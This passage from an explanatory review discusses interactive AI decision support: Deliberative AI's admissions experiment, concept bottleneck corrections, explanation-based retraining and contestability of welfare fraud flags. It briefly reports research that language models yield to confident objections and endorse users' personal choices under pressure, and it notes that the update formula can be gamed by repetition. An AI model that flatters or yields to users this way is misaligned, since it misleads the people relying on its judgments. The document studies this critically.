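The formula also rewards repetition and exaggeration. It starts from the AI's current weight, so if the reviewer with the fairly strong argument repeated it and got the same score, the weight would fall from +4 to −0.5. A reviewer who wanted the AI to settle at −5 immediately could claim to believe the weight should be −23, because −5 is halfway between +13 and −23.

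### A language model as judge of arguments

Everything in the formula except S comes from the reviewer or the prediction model. S depends on how well a language model judges arguments, and later studies give reasons for caution. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models and people often respond differently to the same argument, and that the size of the difference depends on how the argument is written and its persuasion strategy. A reviewer who writes well might therefore move the AI further than a colleague with a better point. In tests for *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casual but confident objections persuaded language models 84.5 percent of the time, and the models gave up right answers as well as wrong ones. Objections that contained more reasoning did more to correct mistakes.

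A fixed formula still has an advantage over letting the language model decide how much to concede. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, graded 103,939 replies from language models under pressure from users. The models almost never gave up well-established facts (1.3 percent), but they endorsed users' personal choices in 77.0 percent of conversations. How much a diversity statement should count is closer to a choice than to a fact, so a language model would probably agree with most reviewers if it decided alone. In Deliberative AI, the language model can only influence the size of a concession, which stays moderate when the prediction model is fairly certain.

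### A concession that lasts for one application

The formula changes the AI's weights only for the applicant under discussion and leaves the prediction model unchanged. If the next applicant has the same grade average, the AI starts again from +13, and the reviewer has to repeat the argument. A lasting correction requires changing the model itself.

Users could easily misunderstand the AI's updates. Five of the 48 believed that the AI was learning from the discussion, and Ma and colleagues warn that people may overestimate a system that appears to learn. Most users liked the updates, and 19 said they felt listened to and respected. But 11 thought the AI changed its weights too much, and 13 didn't know why or how it changed them. One wondered whether the AI had responded to the argument or had been programmed to follow the user. Both are true to some extent, since the argument affects how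 far the weight moves, but the formula always moves it toward the user.

Ma and colleagues also ask who is accountable if a discussion changes the AI's correct prediction to a wrong one. Deliberative AI's screen shows part of the record needed to answer that, namely the first and latest overall predictions of both the reviewer and the AI. An auditor would also need the argument, its score and the AI's uncertainty to work out why the prediction changed.

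### An experiment with 153 people and four applicants

Ma and colleagues compared three ways of deciding on applications. Fifty-four people decided alone, 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with a feature attribution, and then decided, and 48 used Deliberative AI. All were crowd workers in the United States who had been admitted to an American graduate program, but none took part as an admissions committee member. After a practice case, each judged four applicants.

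| | Ordinary explanation | Deliberative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Over-reliance | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Under-reliance | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Median seconds per case | 33 | 236 |

All the differences except the one in under-reliance were statistically significant. Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations where the person's final decision was also wrong. Unlike RSR, it includes cases where the person would have made the same mistake without the AI. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's right recommendations where the person's final decision was wrong.

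The gain in accuracy is about 0.3 of a case per person, from 2.1 to 2.4 right answers out of four. The lower trust looks justified, because the AI was right on only about half of these cases, and even a rating of 4.47 is above the middle of the scale. People with ordinary explanations were significantly more confident in their decisions than people who decided alone, but no more accurate. Ma and colleagues call this "illusionary confidence".

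These results contrast with those of the loan approval experiment, where conversation made people give up more of their correct answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of conversational advice, cites some experiments in which multi-turn exchanges improved appropriate reliance and others in which they produced over-reliance on wrong advice. Several differences between the loan and admissions experiments could explain their contrasting results. In Ma and colleagues' admissions experiment, people had to commit to a view on every attribute before they saw the AI's, and the AI asked them to defend their weights instead of only answering their questions. The AI was also wrong more often, which gave them more chances to notice its weaknesses.

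### What the choice of cases hides

Ma and colleagues chose applicants who were hard for both people and the model to assess, because they think deliberation is most useful for such cases. When the AI is right only half the time, any method that makes people follow it less will reduce over-reliance with little downside.

The reported rates allow a rough estimate of how the comparison would change with a better AI:

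accuracy = share of cases the AI gets right × (1 − under-reliance) + share it gets wrong × (1 − over-reliance)

| Cases the AI gets right | Ordinary explanation | Deliberative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first row is close to the measured results. If the AI were right in 80 percent of cases, as the model was on its test applications, the advantage of deliberation would shrink to about one percentage point, and people in both groups would do much worse than the model alone. If the AI were right in more than about 86 percent of cases, ordinary explanations would work slightly better than deliberation. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a better AI in the same way, which is doubtful, since an AI that makes good points may persuade people more often. Ma and colleagues also say that their results may not hold when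 the AI performs well.

People who deliberated with the AI also moved very little toward its predictions. The median "weight of advice", which is 0 when someone keeps their first prediction and 1 when they adopt the AI's, was 0.085 with Deliberative AI and 0.538 with ordinary explanations. At these medians, someone who first gave an applicant a 40 percent chance and then saw the AI predict 60 percent would end at about 42 percent after deliberating, but at about 51 percent after reading an explanation.

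Deliberation may therefore have helped mainly by making people ignore an AI that gave poor advice. Ma and colleagues reply that under-reliance didn't rise, so people must have been judging case by case. That is a fair point, but each person saw only about two correct recommendations, which makes a modest rise hard to detect. The comparison with people who decided alone matters more, and Deliberative AI's advantage over them was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that deliberation did less harm than ordinary explanations did, but not that consulting the AI was better than deciding without it.

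The experiment also can't show which part of the system made the difference. Users of Deliberative AI weighed ten attributes separately, learned how each applicant compared with the rest, and saw the AI change its weights, while the other groups did none of this. Thinking through the attributes one by one might have been enough to produce the effect. Ma and colleagues propose testing the parts separately.

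*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also supports their concern about hard cases. People in the study worked on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Help based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time, so they added least on the questions where correction was most needed.

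If a university reserved deliberation for applications about which its model is uncertain, reviewers would be arguing with the AI in the cases where the formula makes it easiest to persuade, and almost any argument would sway it.

Time is another obstacle. At 236 seconds each, 500 applications would take about 33 hours, compared with less than five hours with ordinary explanations. Ma and colleagues first tried eight or ten cases per person, but sessions lasted more than an hour, and after three or four cases people stopped discussing and just dragged the sliders. Accuracy with Deliberative AI seemed to improve from case to case, though the trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). If fatigue sets in after the fourth case, reviewers with a long list might not benefit from the practice.

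### Bias by country

The prediction model favored American applicants. It added 11 points to the chance of admission for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia, a difference of 15 points between two otherwise identical people. Ma and colleagues knew this and used two American and two Asian applicants to see whether anyone would notice.

In their conversations, 15 of the 48 people identified the bias. One asked why an applicant should lose points for their country and said it could be seen as racist. The other 33 had the same weights on their screens but didn't mention the bias. It isn't possible to say whether conversation helped the 15 notice it, because people given ordinary explanations could also see the model's weight for country but had no chat in which to object to it.

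The update formula also handles objections to bias poorly. Suppose a reviewer sets the weight for country to 0 and makes a fairly strong argument, with S at 0.6 and the AI's uncertainty at 0.4. The AI's weight for an American applicant falls from +11 to +5.5. If nationality shouldn't count at all, this compromise preserves half of the unfairness, though a compromise may be reasonable when two people disagree about how much grades should count. The reviewer makes the final decision and can disregard the remaining 5.5 points, but the model adds the full 11 points again for the next American applicant.

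A student from Asia whose reviewer noticed nothing would not learn that country had counted, and could not enter an argument of their own.

### Asking questions instead of giving answers

Deliberative AI presents its own opinion and defends it. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several roles an AI could play, including a peer, a coach, and a provocateur who challenges assumptions. Deliberative AI is closest to a peer. Other researchers have tried systems that challenge or extend a person's reasoning without arguing for a weight of their own.

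In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had an AI phrase its explanations as questions. In their experiment, 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. One statement, shown in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, cited the repeal of a British equality bill as evidence that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity. The system asked whether the failure of one bill meant that other government actions would fail too, rather than calling the argument a faulty generalization.

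People who received such questions were better at spotting flawed statements than both people who received no feedback and those who received ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people more inclined to look for further information before deciding.

The result is encouraging because a question leaves the last step of the reasoning to the person. But the AI was always right, so its questions always pointed toward a real weakness when there was one. A wrong AI could ask similar questions about sound reasoning and lead people to abandon it. Logic is also unusually easy to check because the statement contains everything needed to answer the question. An admissions reviewer can't determine by reasoning alone whether a middling school rank really predicts failure.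 Microsoft recommends testing such techniques with a system's actual users because measures against over-reliance can backfire.

*Questions* (2025) classifies questions for a "reflection machine" that would prompt decision-makers to examine their own reasoning, and connects the idea to the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. These questions could help a reviewer remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 of the Act mentions. The system would also not need to be able to accept an argument, because the reviewer answers the questions privately.

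### Extending the person's own reasoning

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further by starting from the person's own reasoning. They built two GPT-4o assistants for people choosing investments. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked people to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with comments in bold that pointed out gaps, such as too much money in one region. They instructed ExtendAI to avoid recommending specific funds.

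In the loan example, ExtendAI would not give a recommendation. The officer would write that two missed payments justify a refusal, and ExtendAI might insert a question in the text about whether both dates fell in the same month.

Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor by choosing among 31 funds. They decided once without help, then once with each assistant, RecommendAI and ExtendAI, in random order. With RecommendAI, 45 percent of trades came from its suggestions. With ExtendAI, 23 percent of trades were not in the plan people had written beforehand, so it changed decisions less. People spread their money slightly more evenly across countries after using ExtendAI, but the differences were small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests.

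Before participants saw the results of their choices, 86 percent felt confident after using RecommendAI and 67 percent after using ExtendAI. Once they saw the results, 43 percent were satisfied with their outcome from RecommendAI and 67 percent with their outcome from ExtendAI. Reicherts and colleagues take this as a sign that people who wrote out their reasons understood the risks better. However, the researchers invented the price movements, so satisfaction also depended on how those movements happened to affect each portfolio.

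People spent about 17 minutes on the decision with ExtendAI, half of it writing, and nine minutes with RecommendAI. Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some found recommendations easier to act on, while others felt that RecommendAI had left them out of their own decision.

ExtendAI's dependence on what the person writes is also its main weakness. More people said that RecommendAI gave them new insights (67 percent, against 52 percent for ExtendAI), and several felt that ExtendAI only confirmed what they already thought. One admitted to looking for sentences that supported their strategy, and another warned that confirmation could make them overconfident. An admissions officer who shares a blind spot with the model would get little help from comments on their written reasons alone.

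Timing also mattered, as people who were still making up their minds found ExtendAI's comments useful, while those who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to dismiss them. One participant said that people who already have a plan treat the feedback as noise because they want to believe in the plan. RecommendAI had the opposite problem, because its suggestions arrived before people had thought for themselves. Deliberative AI gives its opinion only after the reviewer has committed to a weight for all ten attributes. This protects the reviewer from anchoring, but it may also be one reason at least a quarter of its users didn't move toward the AI at all.

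## Correcting a model through its explanations

Deliberative AI leaves its prediction model unchanged, however good a reviewer's argument is. In other models, the explanation is part of the calculation, so correcting the explanation changes the output. Some corrections affect only the case under review, and in experiments these have improved people's accuracy modestly at best. Others retrain the model, which can remove an error permanently but also changes the results of people whose cases were not under discussion.

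### Concepts between the x-ray and the grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up an older idea and applied it to modern neural networks. Their models first predict concepts that a person can name, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. In symbols:

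ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the x-ray, g is the part of the model that predicts the concepts ĉ, and f is the part that turns the concepts into the grade ŷ. The concepts form a "bottleneck" because the x-ray can influence the grade only through them.

An invented example shows what a correction does. Suppose that grades run from 0 to 3, that g scores three concepts on the same scale, and that f is a weighted sum:

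severity = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.1 × calcification

For one patient, the model predicts 1 for narrowing, 3 for bone spurs and 1 for calcification:

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.8

This rounds to grade 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spurs are a flaw in the image and changes their score to 0:

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6

The grade drops to 1. The radiologist only had to recognize that there were no spurs, and didn't need to know the right grade. With a network that goes straight from the x-ray to the grade, the radiologist could only have rejected the grade of 2. But the model can't check the correction, so it would have lowered the grade even if the spurs had been real.

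A loan officer makes the same kind of correction when they change the number of missed payments from two to one and see the score rise to 52. The invented credit score needs no concept layer because its inputs already have names. Concept models are more useful when the input is an image, a letter or a caseworker's notes.

### Simulated corrections and hidden information

Koh and colleagues trained their knee models on 36,369 examples with ten concepts. Before any corrections, the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded. Replacing two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

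A simulated expert never overlooks or introduces a mistake. Koh and colleagues therefore call their similar results for photographs of birds optimistic, and say that studies with people would be needed to show that a radiologist and model are better together.

Even perfect corrections can fail if a concept's score carries information about something else. When developers train both parts of a model together and reward right answers much more than right concepts, g can learn scores that help f but no longer measure the concepts accurately. It might score bone spurs at 2.4 when the true value is 2, because the extra 0.4 reflects something else in the image that tends to occur with severe arthritis. A radiologist who enters the true value then removes information that f relies on. When Koh and colleagues trained a model in this way, replacing its concepts with the true ones made it slightly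 less accurate.

Researchers call this problem leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that standard concept models can make more errors when somebody corrects several concepts at once, and attributed this to leakage. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained to limit how much information their concepts carry became steadily more accurate as a program corrected more concepts.

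Developers can also train the two parts separately, so that f learns from the true concepts and not from g's hidden signals. In the knee experiment, this version was the most accurate once the program had corrected all ten concepts, but slightly less accurate than the others without any corrections. To choose the better version, a hospital would therefore need to know how often its radiologists will make corrections.

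### What happened when people made the corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a concept model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten images of skin conditions, seven of which the model diagnosed correctly. Seven participants changed the model's concepts, making 93 changes in total. These changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes diagnosed 78.6 percent of images correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none.

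Furby and colleagues think the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. A dermatologist might correct a sign they consider decisive, but if f gives it almost no weight, the correction would fix the explanation and leave the diagnosis wrong. Correcting the weight would require changing f, which would affect every later patient.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, and 23 of the 52 who could change the model's concepts did so. They agreed with the model 86.7 percent of the time in games where they made changes and 77.1 percent of the time in the others, but the changes did not significantly improve accuracy.

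The largest test so far has more encouraging results. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two experiments with 705 people recruited online. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure. The other sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

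| What people received | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who saw the concepts scored higher than the unaided group and the model alone, which scored 80 percent. This would amount to complementarity, but the margin over the model is only two or three points, and Bogani and colleagues didn't test whether it could be due to chance. People who could see the concepts but not change them did about as well as those who could change them, so being able to correct them added little on average.

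More than a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Those who did were 86 percent accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. They may simply have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaving out the inactive people made no difference in the email task. They conclude that corrections help when people find the task hard but the concepts easy to recognize. Most people can see whether a bird has a striped chest even if they have never heard of a Savannah sparrow, but whether an email applies time pressure is partly a matter of opinion.

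People also spoiled some concepts that the model had detected correctly. In the sparrow task, they changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. At those rates, if a model detected 57 of 60 concepts correctly, people would fix one of its three mistakes and introduce about three new ones. This calculation assumes that they leave their changes in place, but some people change a concept only to see what happens. The more accurate a model's concepts are, the better people have to be at spotting mistakes for their corrections to help.

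Sometimes the labels that define a correct concept are wrong. In the bird photographs that researchers commonly use, all photographs of a species have the same labels, so a bird photographed from behind may be labeled as having a striped breast that isn't visible. Bogani and colleagues checked their photographs by hand to avoid this. An agency that trained a model on caseworkers' old notes would have to check whether the caseworkers always used "neglect" to mean the same thing.

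### Turning concepts up and down in a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs trained with a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts, which language models don't normally have. For any passage the model writes, a user can see which concepts contributed to it and turn them up or down. Madsen and colleagues say that users can correct the model's behavior this way without retraining it. They also report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times as much computing power.

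Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested such corrections on medical messages, some of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. In a set written by physicians, Steerling-8B caught 47 of 132 hazards and missed 85. The researchers identified the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and set them to different levels. The best setting led the model to catch 17 hazards it had missed, but also to miss 25 it had caught:

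47 + 17 − 25 = 39

The corrected model therefore caught eight fewer hazards than the original. Changing 20 concepts at random fixed 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. The best setting also turned the hazard concepts off completely, although anyone going by their names would have turned them up, so the names were evidently a poor guide to what changing a concept would do.

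A possible reason is that the prediction doesn't depend only on the named concepts. Steerling-8B also has a channel for information that those concepts don't cover, so the model can still use that information after somebody changes a concept. Koh and colleagues warned that such a side channel would make it impossible to correct one concept cleanly.

Basu and colleagues had more success with a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a method that doesn't use named concepts. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it caught hazards and when it missed them, then added a multiple of that difference to its internal states as it answered. At the highest strength, this fixed 19 of 79 misses and broke four of 65 correct detections. However, they tested the method on the same cases they had used to calculate the difference. Both models are small, and the best current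 ones would probably miss fewer hazards to begin with.

Gentler changes may do less damage. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that, in an image classifier, a mild adjustment of the concepts best balanced correcting wrong answers with preserving right ones. Basu and colleagues' results show why anyone who applies a correction to many cases has to count the right answers it spoils as well as the wrong ones it fixes.

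### Penalizing a model for its reasons

A radiologist who removes the same false bone spur from a model's reading of every x-ray taken on one faulty machine would rather correct the model once. Explanatory interactive learning is a way to do this. The system shows a person some of its decisions with an explanation of each, the person marks the parts of the explanations that are wrong, and developers use these marks to retrain the model. The cycle then repeats.

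The aim is a model that is right for good reasons. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicted risk for pneumonia patients. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals gave patients with asthma better care. The model was accurate on past records, but using it to decide who needed care would have endangered those patients. A doctor could see at once that the reason was wrong.

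Training adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Ross and colleagues add a penalty for bad reasons to the usual loss:

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd × Gₙd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

Gₙd = ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ) / ∂xₙd

- The first term penalizes wrong answers. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to k. The term shrinks as the model gives the correct answers a higher probability.
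- The second term penalizes wrong reasons. Gₙd, the gradient, measures how strongly the prediction for case n responds to a small change in input d. Aₙd is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant to that case, and 0 otherwise. Squaring the product makes the penalty the same whether the input raises or lowers the prediction.
- The third term discourages large values of the model's internal weights θᵢ, a standard way to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data.
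- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

Suppose a credit model's gradient is 0.3 for an applicant's neighborhood and 0.5 for missed payments, and λ₁ is 10. An officer marks the neighborhood as irrelevant and leaves missed payments unmarked:

10 × (1 × 0.3)² + 10 × (0 × 0.5)² = 0.9

If training reduces the gradient for the neighborhood to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.1. The model can still use missed payments without penalty. It can also still use the neighborhood a little if that improves its answers enough. Ross and colleagues intended this because the person who marked the input may be mistaken. They recommend setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much larger, training puts too little weight on right answers and the model ends up guessing.

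The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a gray patch added in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicated the digit. A network trained on them was right 99.6 percent of the time, but only 55 percent of the time on new images with random shades. When they marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy on the new images rose to about 96 percent, the accuracy of a network trained without patches.

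The patches were easy to mark because the researchers had put them there. Ross and colleagues point out that marks can be hard to specify because single pixels mean little to a person. For cases where nobody knows the right reasons, they propose training one model, marking the inputs it relied on most, training another that avoids those inputs, and repeating this until accuracy drops. An expert can then compare several accurate models and choose the one with the best reasons. A lender could use this method to find out whether it needs a suspect input.

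### Explaining corrections to a message sorter

Before this work on neural networks, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, had tested whether ordinary people could correct a simpler model through its explanations. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It showed people which words had led to each decision, with bars showing how strongly each word pointed to either sport. People could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. Raising the hockey bar for "stanley" had the same effect as the word occurring more often in hockey messages. The program recalculated its decisions at once and marked what had changed, and people could undo their edits.

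The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations. The second group could only put messages into the correct folder. Both versions started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and everyone had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

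| | Explanations and word changes | Sorting messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by hand | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score when the classifier used all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People with explanations understood the program 52 percent better and produced a better classifier from about a quarter as many sorted messages.

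The third row of the table qualifies the result. EluciDebug used only a few selected words to keep its explanations short. When the researchers recalculated the results with every word in the sorted messages, the people who had only sorted messages got the better classifier, because they had supplied far more examples. Correcting a model's reasons is therefore most useful when examples are scarce. A lender with records of a million repaid loans would gain less accuracy this way, though a loan officer may still know that a pattern in those records is unfair or out of date.

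### Corrections that only improve the explanation

Explanatory learning depends on people marking reasons correctly. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, with two experiments and 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked the face a model had found, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, their final box covered 69 percent of the true area on average when the original box was wrong, and only 80 percent when it was right, so they had moved some correct boxes away from the face. Coverage was 88 percent on easy photographs and 62 percent on hard ones.

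Pesenti and colleagues considered this quality generally satisfactory, and found that it hardly mattered whether people saw the model's mistakes early or late. But the model was fictitious, so the experiments couldn't show whether such marks would have improved a real one. The result for hard photographs is a concern because these systems usually ask people about the cases the model is least certain about, which are often hard for people too.

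Accurate marks can also produce a model that only looks right. Ross and colleagues' method penalizes the gradient, which describes only how the model responds to small changes near the cases it has seen. The model may also find the same information in other features. If an officer marks the neighborhood as irrelevant, retraining may shift its influence to the distance between the applicant's home and the nearest branch. The neighborhood then disappears from the explanation, but applicants from poor areas get the same refusals as before.

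The new explanation would not reveal this, and the officer might trust the model more than before. Ross and colleagues' experiment with the gray patches suggests that a better check is to test the retrained model on cases where the suspect pattern no longer holds. A lender could similarly compare how often the old and new models refuse applicants who live in different neighborhoods but have similar finances.

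### Who should be allowed to change a shared model

Kulesza and colleagues hold that a system should always honor a user's feedback. This makes sense in their experiment, where each person trained their own email classifier, since nobody else knows better which folder a person's message belongs in. But a credit model scores everyone who applies, so if it honored every credit officer's feedback, an applicant's score would depend partly on the opinions of officers who had never seen the application.

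Some of that feedback would correct errors and some would express preferences. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes tasks with one right answer, where feedback corrects a mistake, from more subjective tasks, where it brings the model closer to the user's own way of thinking. Whether an applicant's two payments fell within one hospital stay has a right answer, and an officer can reasonably settle it for that applicant. How much illness should excuse a missed payment has no right answer, and the lender has to settle it for all applicants.

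Staff may also have their own reasons to change a model, a fear Allegheny County had about its hotline workers. For example, an officer with a monthly lending target might mark inconvenient facts as irrelevant.

These risks are a reason to separate the power to correct a case from the power to change the model. Officers could correct facts about an applicant and see the score change immediately, with a record of what they changed and why. They could also propose changes to the model's reasons. Someone responsible for the model would test each proposal on past applications with known outcomes before adopting it, and count the decisions it improved and those it made worse for each group of applicants. Kulesza and colleagues' principle that changes should be reversible also applies here, so the lender should keep the old version of the model.

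Allegheny County's developers did something similar when staff doubts helped persuade them to drop one of the tool's predictions. But this approach is slow, and Kulesza and colleagues note that people stop giving feedback to a system that appears to ignore it, so officers would need to be told what happened to their proposals.

The AI Act may give private lenders a reason not to fix known errors in an old credit model, because its oversight rules apply once somebody substantially modifies the model. If retraining on officers' corrections counted as such a modification, a lender could avoid the oversight duties by ignoring those corrections.

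## Contesting a welfare fraud flag

Loan officers and radiologists who correct a model can at least see what it produced, but the person a decision is about often sees only the result. To challenge the decision, they need information about how it was made, a reason the institution will accept, and often someone's help.

Welfare fraud flags can be hard to contest. CAF, the French family benefits agency, uses a model to predict which households are likely to have committed fraud. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model covers 13 million households and flags 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Its training data came from earlier investigations and the overpayments connected with them. Honest mistakes can also cause overpayments, so the model may partly predict who has trouble with the forms.

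The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a household and converts the sum into a probability. The agency could therefore easily give a household a faithful list of the facts that raised its score, but the household would not learn from the list what to say in its defense.

### An interface for social counselors

Social counselors help people deal with welfare agencies, so they are likely to meet clients whom a model has flagged. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with counselors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a welfare fraud detection system. They first analyzed what counselors needed to know, then derived requirements from those needs, and finally designed and evaluated interfaces as rough mock-ups and detailed prototypes.

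The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. Their interest in procedure makes sense, because a client with a good argument still has to know where to send it and by when. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to their emotional effect on clients. For example, an accurate statement that a recent separation raised someone's fraud score may still be painful to read.

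Schmude and colleagues found that explanations can help counselors identify reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with the client. Conversational explanations let counselors ask further about whatever seemed relevant. Human intervention was still crucial, because a challenge involves the counselor, the client and the agency, and an interface can support only part of that process.

These qualitative findings about a design can't show how many mistaken flags an agency would withdraw. In the loan approval experiment, people gave up correct answers after discussing wrong advice with a chatbot, and a detailed account of a mistaken flag might similarly convince a counselor that the agency has a case. A counselor who is on the client's side may be harder to persuade, but one who was persuaded might advise the client to give up, and the agency would never hear of the challenge.

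### Recourse and contestability

The refused applicant with two missed payments in the invented credit score could seek recourse by paying on time from now on so that a later application succeeds. They could also contest the refusal by showing that one of the recorded missed payments belongs to somebody with the same name, in which case the lender has to correct its record and raise the score to 52. Recourse is of little use to someone wrongly suspected of fraud, because advice on how to avoid being flagged again doesn't clear them.

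In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König define formally when a decision is open to challenge. They start from the fact that the institution wants to know about a person, which they call y. For a lender, y is 1 if the person will repay and 0 if not. They then distinguish three decisions:

d* = y

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

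- d* is the decision the lender would make if it could see the future.
- d(x) is the best decision the lender could make from the true facts x about the person. Here p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender tolerates.
- d̂(x̃) is the actual decision. It uses the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded facts x̃, and either could be wrong.

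A decision is epistemically contestable if d̂ differs from d, meaning the lender misjudged what the facts support. It is normatively contestable if d̂ differs from d*, meaning the lender was wrong about the person.

Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability above 80 percent. One applicant's true record implies 90 percent, but the model estimates 70 because the file contains a stranger's missed payment. The lender's refusal is epistemically contestable. Another applicant's true record implies 70 percent, which is also the model's estimate. If this applicant would have repaid, the refusal is normatively contestable, although the lender made no mistake with the information it had.

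Both definitions hold an institution to its own standards, which gives it a reason to accept a successful challenge without a lawsuit. They don't help an applicant who thinks 80 percent is too strict.

A lender has to predict whether someone will repay, but a household accused of fraud has either broken the rules or it hasn't, and documents may prove which. A household can therefore show that an accusation of fraud is false. Challenging the flag itself is harder, because a flag means only that a household is worth investigating, and that can be a reasonable judgment about an innocent one.

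### Errors somewhere nearby

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and a counterfactual explanation says that €10 more in monthly income would have led to approval. The applicant objects that two people this similar should get the same decision. If that is right, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval, in which case the lender should refuse both.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the intuition about similar people is correct, a counterfactual can show only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant's case, which they call "somewhere contestability". The applicant's own refusal could still be correct.

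They reach similar results for two other methods. One is LIME, a form of feature attribution that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behavior around one case. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, when most people would expect the opposite. At best, this shows that some of the model's probabilities for similar cases are inaccurate. All the decisions could still be right, since a lender that requires 80 percent would refuse the loan whether the estimate was 60 or 65.

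Anchors, the other method, looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision. It might find that the model refuses nearly everybody with a short employment history. An applicant who believes that a high salary is reason enough for a loan could then point out that this conflicts with the model's treatment of people who have both a high salary and a short history. If the applicant is right and there are enough such people, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about this applicant.

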